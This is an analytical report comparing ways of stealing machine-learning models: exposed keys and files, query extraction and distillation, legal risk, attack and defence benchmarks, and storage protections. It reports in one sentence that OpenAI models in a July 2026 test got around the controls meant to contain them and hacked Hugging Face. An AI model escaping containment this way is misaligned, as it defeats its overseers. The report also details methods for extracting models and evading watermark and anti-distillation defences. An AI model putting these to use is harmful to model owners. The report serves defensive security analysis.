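Counts of leaked keys are far larger. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, found about 29 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, and leaks of keys for AI services rose by 81%. These are counts of keys, not companies, and many of the keys will belong to students, hobbyists or small projects with nothing worth stealing. In its 2025 report, GitGuardian found that 70% of the valid secrets it had detected in 2022 still worked.

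Practitioners give a different kind of evidence. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, the 6.6% who said that third parties could reach their training data were only about 18 people out of 271. If the respondents were a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.066 \times 0.934}{271}} \approx 0.03$$

which puts the true share between roughly 4% and 10%. The survey covers only permitted access, though, so it says little about accidents. Someone whose company had left a key in public code would probably answer "no", because people who know about such a key usually remove it.

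A thorough search found at least one secret at 65% of the companies, but neither that figure nor the other percentages here measure the chance that a particular attacker can take a particular company's model. Comparing the 65% with an extraction that works nine times in ten therefore doesn't show that the two routes are about equally reliable.

### What goes unreported

An exposed artifact also hasn't necessarily been stolen. Wiz could open DeepSeek's database, but that doesn't show whether a rival had downloaded it, and an owner may have no record of downloads.

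The lack of known copies also does not show that exposures are harmless. A thief who trains a private model on stolen data has every reason to keep quiet, and outsiders might never recognise the result. Suppose ten companies expose artifacts, and each exposure has a one-in-three chance of leading to a copy. The chance of hearing about no copies would be $(2/3)^{10}$, or about 2%, if every copy became known, but $(14/15)^{10}$, or about 50%, if only one in five did.

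First notices can be too reassuring as well. Fireworks published its first one three days after finding the break-in. Suppose there was an even chance beforehand that the intruder had reached datasets, and a 30% chance that three days of work would uncover it if so. After finding nothing, the probability is still

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5} \approx 41\%$$

These numbers are invented, but early searches of large systems often miss things, and both Fireworks and Notion had to add to their first accounts. A count of incidents based only on the October notice would have included stolen keys but no exposed weights.

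The law also affects which incidents become public. Uber filed notices with state attorneys general because US states require companies to report breaches of certain personal data, such as driver's licence numbers. These laws generally don't cover a company's own weights or training code. OpenAI did not announce the break-in at its employee forum, reportedly because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. The public learned of it from the Times more than a year later. Model thefts may therefore be missing from the public record even when the owner knows about them. Incidents that involve both artifacts and personal data, like those at Notion and Cursor, are more likely to appear.

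Security companies such as Wiz and GitGuardian add a bias in the other direction, because they sell protection against the leaks they count and a shocking exposure makes better publicity than a secure storage folder. Their findings can still be accurate, but the cases they choose are a poor guide to how often an ordinary company leaves a model file exposed.

Extraction through queries also goes unrecorded, especially when it is small. Anthropic noticed campaigns that used millions of exchanges and thousands of accounts, but a customer needs only sixteen queries to solve for the parameters of the Fraud Detection Handbook's logistic regression, and those would look like ordinary use. If the customer then keeps the copy private, the owner has nothing to report. We therefore can't tell which route attackers use more often by counting the publicly known thefts on each.

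## Comparing the routes on cost and reliability

An attacker choosing between the routes would consider the access each one needs, its cost, the quality of the copy, the chance of detection and the legal consequences. Experiments and incidents give some evidence on the first four. As for the legal consequences, a customer who misuses a model's answers risks much less than someone who takes the model file.

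### Legal risk

Under US law, breaking into a company's network to copy a model is a crime, while paying for access and training a rival model on the answers is usually only a breach of contract. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that AI developers had enforced their terms of use only by suspending accounts, and that none had gone to court to seek damages or an injunction.

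Henderson and Lemley doubt that such a lawsuit would succeed. Copyright probably doesn't protect a model's outputs, which weakens contract claims over them too. Many developers also train on text scraped from websites, sometimes against those sites' terms, so they may not want courts to enforce such terms strictly. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so a company that buys recorded chats from a reseller may not be bound by the model owner's terms.

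The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* that people who are allowed to use a system don't break this law just by using it for a forbidden purpose. To break it, they have to enter a part of the system that is closed to them. A paying customer who extracts a model therefore probably doesn't break this law.

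Distillers who lose their accounts and return under false names may be criminally liable, according to Sokhansanj's *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026). It cites a case in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had used other people's credentials to get records from a public state website. Anthropic's February accusations involved about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, so a large distillation campaign may carry much more legal risk than a small extraction through one legitimate account. The model's owner still has to prove who was behind the queries, which is difficult when they arrive through many accounts and intermediaries, according to Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law*.

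Trade-secret law is less settled. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Sarah Tishler, the lawyer who wrote Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, thinks model weights and training methods easily qualify. But anyone may lawfully buy a product and study how it works, and querying a public model looks a lot like that.

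In the nearest precedent, a bot collected more than 43 million quotes from an insurance website in four days. A federal appeals court held in 2020 that collecting public information on a scale no human could manage may be improper. Tishler thinks a court could easily apply this to distillation. Sokhansanj considers that very unlikely under current law, because the insurance case also involved a private database and allegedly copied code. Elon Musk has admitted in court that his company xAI partly distilled OpenAI's models, but he called it standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own, a defense he could hardly have used for a stolen model file.

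Thieves who take files face much heavier penalties. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, faced up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine on each of seven counts of economic espionage, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* (2026). Actual sentences can be far shorter.

Not every copied file involves a break-in, though. Using a leaked key resembles using someone else's password, so it is probably a crime. Opening a folder that anyone can read is less clearly a crime, because there is no barrier to get around. The folder's owner may also struggle to show that it took reasonable steps to keep the file secret. A user already lawfully possesses a model inside a phone app, and Henderson and Lemley argue that misusing something you lawfully have isn't hacking. The app's licence may still forbid the misuse.

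Congress may narrow the difference between the routes. A House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April 2026, but in mid-November *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass it. A separate bill from October would develop federal guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

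### The routes side by side

In this table, "cost after access" leaves out whatever the attacker spends on getting the access in the first place.

| Route | Access needed | Cost after access | Best fidelity | Chance of detection | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | A customer account | Cents for a simple model; around $1 million or more for a large distillation campaign | Every tested input for simple models; 97% for an image classifier | Low for sixteen queries, high for millions | Usually a contract matter; possibly a crime if accounts are false |
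| Training data | Stored records, with labels | A training run, plus perhaps $750 to find good settings | About 93% on pictures of clothing | Possibly none from open storage; access logs inside a network | A crime after a break-in; unclear for open storage |
| Data and featurization code | Both, plus any stored values the code uses | The same, without having to invent features | Nearly exact for a logistic regression; otherwise as for data alone | As for data alone | As for data alone |
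| Model file | The complete file and whatever prepares its inputs | Almost nothing for a small model; costly hardware for a large one | Exact, apart from rounding | None for a file inside an app; otherwise as for data | Mainly the licence for a file inside an app; otherwise as for data |

Querying has a higher fidelity figure than taking the training data, but the attacker who reached 97% had sent the target 45,000 of the original CIFAR-10 photographs, and so already had most of what the data route provides.

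The entries for detection have the weakest evidence. There are no published figures for how often owners notice an extraction or a copied file, so the entries rest on single incidents and on what owners can record.

### Cost per successful copy

Once an attacker has an artifact, the remaining work is usually cheap. Getting it from a company of the attacker's choice is another matter, because most attempts may fail. Let $a$ be the cost of one attempt, $p$ its chance of success and $b$ the cost of building the copy afterwards. An attacker who keeps trying needs $1/p$ attempts on average, so

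$$\text{expected cost} = \frac{a}{p} + b$$

Suppose extracting a model through queries costs $1,000 per attempt, works nine times in ten, and requires another $200 of work after it succeeds. The expected cost of a success is $1,000/0.9 + $200, or about $1,311. Suppose a search for exposed artifacts costs $50, succeeds one time in fifty, and requires the same $200 of work afterwards. Its expected cost is $50/0.02 + $200, or $2,700. An attacker who already has the artifact pays only the $200.

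These invented numbers show how people can agree on the facts and still disagree about the claim. Artifacts seem the easier route to someone who looks at the $50 or the $200, but not to someone who looks at the $2,700. At these prices, searching is cheaper than querying if it succeeds more than 4.5% of the time.

The formula also assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. This is roughly true for an attacker who would accept any company's fraud model and can move on to another company after each failure. It is false for an attacker who wants one particular company's model, because if that company has left nothing exposed, repeating the same search will still find nothing.

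An attacker with a chosen target can still search once and fall back on queries if the search fails. At a 2% chance of success, the search saves an average of $22 (0.02 × $1,111) but costs $50, so it isn't worth doing. But if the alternative is distilling a language model, at an illustrative cost of $960,000, a $50 search would break even on average with a one in 19,200 chance of success, provided that what it found could replace the answers.

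Detection adds another cost. With $q$ again as the probability of detection and $L$ as what it costs the attacker,

$$\text{expected cost} = \frac{a + qL}{p} + b$$

Suppose the owner notices one extraction in five, and the attacker then loses $500 in prepaid fees. Suppose also that one search in a hundred leads to the attacker, and that being caught costs $100,000 in fines, legal fees and lost business.

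| Route | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | $1,311 | $1,422 |
| Search for artifacts | $2,700 | $52,700 |
| Artifact already in hand | $200 | $200 |

An attacker who runs a 1% risk of being caught on each search has about a 40% chance of being caught at least once over fifty searches. The formula understates the deterrent because it assumes the attacker carries on after being caught, when an arrest would probably end the attempts.

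The size of $L$ depends heavily on the attacker. It might be far above $100,000 for a rival payment company, which could lose its offices, customers and licence. It might be near zero for a criminal group in a country that won't extradite its members, which brings the cost of searching back down to about $2,700. The penalty also nearly disappears for someone who takes a model out of a phone app, because nobody is watching.

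### How AI changes the price of an intrusion

AI can lower the cost of an attempt and raise its chance of success. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, the hardest cyber range the institute has built. A cyber range is a simulated computer network where people or AI models can practise attacks. In April, the institute had reported the first model to complete one of its earlier ranges, which imitated a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

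OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 attempts without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the costs:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

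At $100 an hour, $168 would pay for less than two hours of a human specialist's time. Twelve successes in twelve attempts suggest a high success rate on this network. If the true rate were below 78%, twelve straight successes would happen less than 5% of the time. If $a$ is $168, an intrusion would cost less than the $1,311 extraction if it succeeded more than about 15% of the time, ignoring penalties.

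Several conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, so members of the public would not get the same results from the same models. No security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error also gave the models a head start. In an earlier description of its ranges, the AI Security Institute explained that they begin once the attacker has some access to the network, and that models are not penalised for setting off alarms. The $168 therefore excludes the cost of gaining that initial access, and the test doesn't measure how often a real company would have noticed the attack.

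Detection could matter more than the cost of computing. If defenders caught one intrusion in ten and being caught cost $100,000, each attempt would cost $10,168 on average, with less than 2% of that going to the AI model. Cheaper AI would then make little difference to a company that fears prosecution, but it would make a large difference to a group that doesn't.

The safeguards may not hold attackers back for long, because people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can remove its safeguards. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts open models about seven months behind the leading closed ones on the institute's earlier range. A 100-million-token attempt on that range cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, whether or not it succeeded. If the same lag applied to Zero Energy, open models would solve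 it around the middle of 2027, but the institute warns that the past lag doesn't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps.

Hansen reports that during a test in July 2026, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face. This is presumably the intrusion that Hugging Face disclosed that month. If so, an AI model has already reached pipeline artifacts at a company with real defences. But one success isn't enough to estimate a success rate, and these models came from one of the leading developers.

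Cheap attempts matter most for companies that attackers used to consider too small to be worth the effort. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that attackers ignored many niche and custom systems because each took so much manual work. A regional payment company's fraud scorer would be one example. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* adds that one AI model saved time and money by building on the progress another had made in a system. If a company doesn't fully repair its system after a break-in, the next one may therefore be cheaper.

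Defenders can use the same tools. Over two weeks, staff at the AI Security Institute used AI models to look for mistakes in the settings of their own cloud platform, and found and fixed several real ones. If many owners did this, fewer artifacts would be exposed and $p$ would fall. It is unclear whether attackers or owners will benefit more.

### Four premises behind the claim

The claim that artifacts are often the easier route combines four premises:

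1. Exposure is common.
2. An exposed artifact gives at least as good a copy as queries would.
3. The work that remains is cheaper than an extraction.
4. Taking the artifact is less visible than sending queries.

Exposure is common on phones, where most Android developers leave their models unprotected. For models on servers, most of the evidence is about leaked keys, and Wiz described only one key that gave access to private models. The claim could still hold for an attacker who would accept any company's model, because they need to find only one careless owner and AI can make a wide search affordable. But this doesn't help an attacker who wants a particular company's model.

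The main obstacle to a good copy is that the most useful artifact usually isn't the one that leaks. Intruders and researchers reached chat logs at DeepSeek, coding traces at Cursor and design discussions at OpenAI, none of which is a working model. Even a neural network retrained on the complete data may match the original no more closely than a good copy extracted through queries. The retrained network would still suit a rival payment company, which needs accurate predictions and couldn't buy the owner's fraud labels from a labelling company. A fraud ring would get less from the data than from the model file.

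Whether the remaining work is cheaper than querying depends on the interface. Copying a logistic regression from precise probabilities can cost a few cents, so an attacker with the training data would save nothing and might spend more on computing. This exception is narrow because it requires a simple model, precise probabilities and customers who can set the features themselves. If any of these is missing, querying can cost far more. At Amazon's old price, copying even the smaller network in the label-only attacks by Ito and colleagues would have cost about $530,000, while anyone with the model file could have copied it for free.

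The legal difference between the routes matters most when comparing the risk of being noticed. An intrusion may be less likely to be noticed than an extraction, but it is a crime, while breaking terms of use is usually a contract matter. An attacker might reasonably prefer a one-in-five chance of losing an account to a one-in-a-hundred chance of prison. However, copying a file from a phone app or an open folder may involve no intrusion and can leave the owner with nothing to notice. People inside a network can also go unnoticed for a long time, as Ding did before Google caught him.

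The claim holds only if all four premises are true of the same artifact, and often they aren't. Logs and leaked keys are exposed more often than model files, but they give a worse copy or none at all. A large company's model file would give a perfect copy, but it is probably among the things the company guards and monitors most closely. Models on phones are the clearest exception, because the most useful artifact there is also the most exposed.

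### Which services and attackers the claim fits

For on-device models, almost any attacker would do better to take the file than to query the model, which takes more work and produces a worse copy. The owner has already put the file on the attacker's device, so the attacker doesn't have to search for it and is unlikely to be detected. Encryption makes the model harder to extract but often fails to protect it. The main exceptions are models that depend on secret preprocessing or on data the phone doesn't hold.

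Internal models, such as the one that assigned programs to computers in Azure, have no public interface. An outsider has to get into the company's network before sending any queries, and that intrusion already carries legal risk. Once the attacker has access, copying the data or the model file is likely to be easier than extracting the model through queries, and it avoids sending a stream of odd requests to the live service. Microsoft's red team found this. The same is true for an employee with a login. Gaining access may still be hard for an outsider.

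For small classifiers sold to the public, the better route depends on the service. If it returns precise probabilities for features the customer can set, queries are cheaper, more reliable and legally safer. A fraud scorer like Radar offers neither precise probabilities nor settable features, so it is much harder to copy through queries, and exposed payment records and featurization code would be worth far more to a rival than query access. An opportunist who comes across those files has the easier route, but a rival targeting one well-run company has no good reason to expect such an exposure and would risk a great deal by breaking in.

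The claim is weakest for frontier language models. Rivals mostly want the model's abilities, and they can get much of that by querying it for a few million dollars. This carries a legal risk, which many evidently accept. They would also need expensive hardware to run a stolen file. Stolen weights would still be better than any distilled copy, and no known series of queries can recover them in full. A government that wants the exact model, for example to run it without its owner's safeguards, therefore has to get the file. It can also spend far more than $168 and has little to fear from US courts.

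## How machine-learning services should be protected

An attacker who can get a model in several ways will usually choose the cheapest one that gives a good enough copy, so making the other routes harder achieves little. Suppose the expected cost of a copy, calculated as in the comparison of the routes, is $5,000 through queries, $2,000 through exposed training data and $20,000 through a bribed employee. The attacker pays the smallest of these:

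$$\min(5{,}000,\ 2{,}000,\ 20{,}000) = 2{,}000$$

If the owner buys a detector that raises the cost of querying to $50,000, the attacker can still steal the training data for $2,000. If the owner instead locks up the training data, raising the cost of stealing it to $30,000, the attacker's cheapest option is querying, at $5,000. The detector is worth buying only after the data is locked up, and it then raises the attacker's cost only to $20,000, the price of a bribe.

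The calculation depends on the attacker. A rival that won't break the law can only send queries, so the detector raises the rival's cost tenfold even if the training data is badly protected. An owner therefore has to decide which attackers matter before deciding what to fix. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) applies the same rule to large AI companies. Extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. For example, a company that guards the main copy of its weights well can still lose them to a thief who takes a forgotten second copy.

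### What query defences cost honest users

A rate limit caps how many queries an account can send. It works best against attacks that need millions of queries, but it doesn't protect a logistic regression that an attacker can solve with sixteen. Attackers can also spread their queries across more accounts. In the attacks Anthropic alleged in February, 16 million exchanges went through about 24,000 accounts, an average of roughly 670 each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A limit strict enough to stop that would also block honest customers with large jobs, such as a merchant who wants to rescore a year of payments.

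Coarser outputs give both attackers and customers less information per query. For example, a merchant who wants to check the riskiest 1% of payments by hand needs a score for each payment, not just a "fraud" or "genuine" label. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that language-model providers have already withdrawn several outputs and controls. Many now restrict token probabilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic return summaries of some models' reasoning instead of the full text. Anthropic has also removed prefill, which let customers write the first words of the model's answer, starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. As a result, customers lose some control over the format of answers and can no longer check each step of the reasoning.

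Traffic detection means looking for accounts whose queries resemble an extraction. Extractors are rare, so even an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent accounts. Suppose 10 of a service's 10,000 customers are distilling its model, and a detector catches all 10 but also flags 1% of the honest ones. It flags about 110 accounts, of which about 100 are innocent. Closing all 110 would be unfair to the honest customers, so someone has to investigate each case.

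Providers can also alter the answers themselves, either to make them worse training material or to add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that a copy might inherit. One common watermark uses a secret key to mark a quarter of the vocabulary as favoured before each token, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose favoured tokens. Ordinary text should contain about 25% favoured tokens. If a suspect model writes $n$ tokens and $g$ of them are favoured, the test is

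$$z = \frac{g - 0.25n}{\sqrt{n \times 0.25 \times 0.75}}$$

With 290 favoured tokens out of 1,000, $z$ is 2.9. Chance alone would produce a $z$ at least this high about 0.2% of the time. The watermark slightly distorts the model's choice of words, which affects honest users too. It doesn't prevent copying, so its value depends on whether the pattern survives in the copy and whether the owner can act on detecting it.

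### Ten defences on the same test

Researchers usually test each defence with their own models, data and attacks, so the results are hard to compare. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six attacks, ten defences and two ways of getting around watermarks under matched conditions. The attacker saw only text and usually sent 1,000 queries. Four-fifths of the questions in the pool came from real conversations with chatbots, and the rest from public tests of mathematics, science and common sense.

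The comparison of attacks used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the target, and each copy started from the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy is the average over six standard tests. Similarity measures how close the copy's answers are in meaning to the target's. Unrelated texts score about 0 and identical texts score 1.

| Attack | How it trains the copy | Accuracy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
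| SeqKD | On the target's full answers | 61.10% | 0.337 |
| Model Leeching | On final answers only, from templated prompts | 61.05% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | On full answers to three starting questions and about a thousand that grow out of them | 59.10% | 0.349 |
| LoRD | By comparing the target's answers with the copy's attempts | 57.41% | 0.289 |
| SODA | To prefer the target's answers to its own | 61.12% | 0.338 |
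| GAD | To fool a second model that tells the two apart | 55.80% | 0.148 |

The simplest method, SeqKD, did about as well as any other. Model Leeching matched SeqKD's accuracy, but its answers were much less similar to the target's. It would therefore suit a thief who wants a capable model, but not someone who wants to predict how the target will answer.

More queries hardly improved the copies' accuracy. SeqKD's accuracy was 60.70% with 100 queries and 60.54% with 10,000, while Model Leeching's fell from 61.68% to 56.30%. Meta had already trained the starting model to follow instructions, so most of the copies' accuracy probably came from that training. The benchmark doesn't report that model's accuracy before extraction, so it ranks the attacks without showing how much accuracy any of them added.

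Liu and colleagues tested the defences on a different pair, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the target and Qwen2.5-7B as the starting point. Three of the ten defences try to spoil the answers as training material. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) steers the target towards tokens that should harm a student, DOGe retrains part of the target, and Trace Rewriting rewrites each answer before the customer sees it. These are the copies' accuracies:

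| Attack | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.62% | 56.79% | 56.55% | 57.28% |
| QEDKS | 63.34% | 59.83% | 63.77% | 62.56% |
| SODA | 57.68% | 58.26% | 57.48% | 57.09% |

The copy's score fell by at most 3.5 points, and it rose in two of the nine combinations. These results would not deter someone from distilling a model. The benchmark also doesn't measure how much worse the altered answers were for customers, and that harm may have outweighed the benefit of even the 3.5-point drop.

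The three traffic detectors, MMD, SEAT and PRADA, checked queries in batches of 50. MMD and SEAT flagged all 20 batches from QEDKS, whose templates and follow-up questions look unlike normal traffic. SeqKD sends ordinary questions, and of its 20 batches MMD flagged none and SEAT flagged one. PRADA flagged one SeqKD batch, no QEDKS batches and one of the four honest batches. Four honest batches are too few to measure false alarms, because a detector that wrongly flags half of all honest traffic would still flag none of the four 6% of the time.

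The three watermarks did no better. One of them, ADFP, left no trace in two of the three copies and a negligible one in the third. GINSEW's signal was stronger than in an unmarked copy for two attacks and weaker for the other. The third, Radioactivity, uses the favoured-token method. Its result is a p-value, the probability of seeing so strong a pattern by chance, so a small number should mean that the copy learned from marked text:

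| Attack | Copy trained on unmarked answers | Copy trained on marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| QEDKS | 0.0000000261 | 0.0000000254 |
| SODA | 0.0275 | 0.177 |

The unmarked QEDKS copy got a result that chance should produce less than once in 38 million tries. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the test would also have flagged the unmarked SODA copy and missed the marked one. This may be because the formula treats every token as an independent draw. If a model keeps repeating phrases that happen to contain favoured tokens, the test counts the same coincidence many times.

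The tenth defence, DuFFin, asks a suspect model 508 multiple-choice questions and measures how often it agrees with the target. It does not alter the target's answers. The three copies agreed with the target on 25%, 25% and 47% of the questions, while four models that were not extracted from it agreed on 28%, 36%, 55% and 71%. The copy scored higher in only 2 of the 12 possible pairings of a copy with one of these four models, when about 6 would be expected by chance. The test was hard because the highest-scoring model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is a smaller model from the target's maker. But a model from the French company Mistral also scored higher than two of the copies.

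An attacker who suspects a watermark can reword the answers before training on them. Liu and colleagues tried a paraphrasing program and a round trip from English to French and back, training the copies with SeqKD. The Radioactivity watermark gave no evidence of copying even without rewording, with a p-value of 0.309, which rose to 0.528 after paraphrasing and 0.797 after translation. The attacker would have done better not to reword the answers, because doing so made the copies worse. Paraphrasing lowered their accuracy by up to 3.6 points and translation by 5.2 to 11.4 points, and both made the copies much less similar to the target.

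These experiments are smaller than real distillation campaigns, which collect millions of answers. A watermark may leave a clearer trace in a student model trained on that much marked text. The benchmark still gives reason to distrust any defence that its inventors have tested against only one attack.

### How attackers adapt to altered answers

Libon and colleagues show how much the assessment of a defence can depend on the attacker it faces. They describe an attacker by the number of queries it can make, the number of different questions it has available, and what the interface allows. Earlier tests of ADS assumed an attacker who asks each question once and trains a student model on whatever answers come back. Against that attacker, ADS cut the student's accuracy by about 40% and the target's by about 20%.

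Libon and colleagues repeated the test with 5,231 school mathematics problems and a more active attacker. Text altered by ADS often contains repeated passages, and just deleting them recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. When the attacker asked again after each wrong answer, using twice as many queries in total, the student almost fully recovered at the three weakest settings of the defence. Where the interface allowed prefill, starting every answer with the word "First" added about five more points. With prefill and more queries, the student almost fully recovered at every setting that left the target reasonably useful.

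The extra queries are hard to forbid because honest customers need them too. If the altered model is right 70% of the time and each try is independent, someone who needs a correct answer has to ask about 1.4 times on average ($1/0.7$). A limit that allows customers this many attempts also allows them to attackers. But attackers must be able to recognise wrong answers, which is easy in mathematics and much harder for essays or legal advice.

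*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence, LADS, that avoids making individual answers worse. A language model picks its tokens partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. LADS groups questions by meaning and gives every account the same seed for its first question in a group, another shared seed for its second, and so on. Each customer still sees normal, varied answers, but a distiller who asks the same question through 50 accounts gets the same answer 50 times.

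In the simplest case, $K$ accounts with $T$ queries each yield only $T$ different answers instead of $KT$. The gap between a student's performance on its training data and on new data typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so 50 accounts leave a gap about $\sqrt{50}$, or seven, times as large as it would otherwise be. Real questions vary more than this. In the language experiments, the distiller had ten wordings of each question, and those in the same group shared a seed 70% of the time:

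| Test | Student | Before training | Ordinary answers | LADS answers | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.59% | 73.39% | 62.72% | 64% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.70% | 73.16% | 60.13% | 74% |
| MATH, competition mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.54% | 28.18% | 22.47% | 61% |
| MATH, competition mathematics | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.20% | 32.66% | 27.57% | 81% |
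| HumanEval, programming | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.70% | 71.95% | 65.20% | 56% |

This effect is much larger than any in the benchmark, and the defence barely affects ordinary customers. But the students still kept more than half of what they would have gained, and the test favoured the defence by asking every question in ten wordings. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that a distiller could weaken the method by asking each question once, or by sending all similar questions through one account. The method also protects less against someone who asks about a wide range of topics, since the questions then fall into more groups. It disadvantages honest users who need many accounts, such as academics running large evaluations, and Diao and colleagues suggest giving them separate access.

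In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American AI companies get better at detecting suspicious use, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance or subscriptions that carry as much traffic as a large business. They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, and sharing information among model developers, cloud platforms and the resellers that pass queries on.

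Sharing looks the most promising of these because distillers spread their queries over many providers, and each provider sees only part of a campaign. Altered answers have the weakest support, given the results above. The agencies themselves report that distillers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Honest customers are less likely to run these checks. If most flagged accounts are innocent, as in the example of 110, most of the people who get worse answers will be paying customers who don't know why.

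### Protecting the stored artifacts

Defences for files are older and better understood than defences for queries, and most of them protect much more than the model. Each covers only some artifacts:

| Protection | What it mainly protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Training data and stored features | People and programs that need the access |
| Secret scanning and rotation | Whatever a leaked key would open | The time until the key changes |
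| Separating research from production | The live model file and live data | Copies that researchers still need |
| Limits on vendors | Datasets and logged outputs | Data the vendor is working on |
| Encryption | Disks, backups and files in transit | Anyone with a valid login |
| Secure hardware | The model file while it runs | Queries, and flaws in the approved software |
| Limits on outbound traffic | Large model files and datasets | Code, small models and know-how |

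Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access their work requires. A live fraud scorer needs to look up one customer's payment history at a time, so its account should be able to do only that. An intruder who takes over the scorer then cannot export the whole table at once and has to request each customer's history separately, which is slow and easy to notice. Microsoft's red team could build its copy of the Azure model because an ordinary login gave access to the training data. Least privilege would have stopped that, but it does little to stop an engineer like Linwei Ding, whose job gave him a reason to read much of what he took.

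Secret scanners search code for text that looks like a password or key. A scanner has to cover old versions, deleted copies and employees' personal accounts, as well as the current code, to find what Wiz found at leading AI companies. Rotation means replacing keys regularly, so that a key from an old leak no longer works. If keys last 90 days and leaks happen at random times, a leaked key works for another 45 days on average. That is much less than the years for which many keys stay valid, but an attacker may need only minutes, so keys that expire after an hour are better where the software supports them.

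Separating research from production keeps experiments away from the systems that serve customers. But researchers often need copies of data or weights, and copies are easy to lose track of. RAND warns about backups, leftover files from training runs and temporary copies that nobody deleted. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Lisa Thiergart said that some developers still kept weights on researchers' own laptops. An owner can't protect copies it doesn't know about, so it has to start by listing them.

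The easiest way for customers to limit the harm from a breach at a vendor is to give the vendor less data and access. If a customer deletes a dataset from the vendor's systems when a job ends, an intruder like the one at Fireworks can't later steal it. A stolen key does much less damage if it opens a single folder for a week than if it opens the whole account indefinitely.

Encryption protects a model against someone who steals a disk or a backup, but not against someone with a valid login, because storage systems automatically decrypt files for any account with permission to read them. A model also has to be decrypted before it can run, which is how researchers recovered encrypted models from phones. Confidential computing, a form of secure hardware, deals with part of this problem. The chip keeps its memory encrypted, and the owner releases the model's decryption key only after the chip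 has proved that it is running approved software, so even the machine's administrator can't read the weights. The experts RAND consulted strongly agreed that this was the right next step, although in mid-2024 they did not consider it ready for everyday use.

Limits on outbound traffic make large models slow to steal. At 10 gigabytes a day, a one-terabyte file would take 100 days to leave the network, but compression can cut this to less than a week, so the limit has to be strict. Some of RAND's experts called this measure extremely useful, while others called it ineffective and harmful to normal work. The size of the service may explain some of the disagreement. A provider that generates 250 billion tokens a day sends out about a terabyte of text, so a cap on its total traffic would have to be high enough to let the whole model through. A cap on a single machine, or on a research cluster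 that serves no customers, is more practical. No cap would protect a model as small as the Fraud Detection Handbook's logistic regression, which consists of sixteen numbers.

### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal the weights of a leading AI model, from guessed passwords to a military takeover. Model extraction and distillation are both on the list. From this it derived five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop:

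| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, least privilege, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals trying their luck | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing, output limits built into hardware |
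| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks, except for weights in use |

The higher levels also require independent layers of security: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If every layer stops half of all attempts, one attempt in four gets through two layers, one in 16 through four and one in 256 through eight. This works only if the layers are independent, because if one administrator's password opens all eight, an attacker has to get past only one.

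RAND's experts largely agreed on the first two levels and disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, is a first attempt to turn that level into requirements for data centres.

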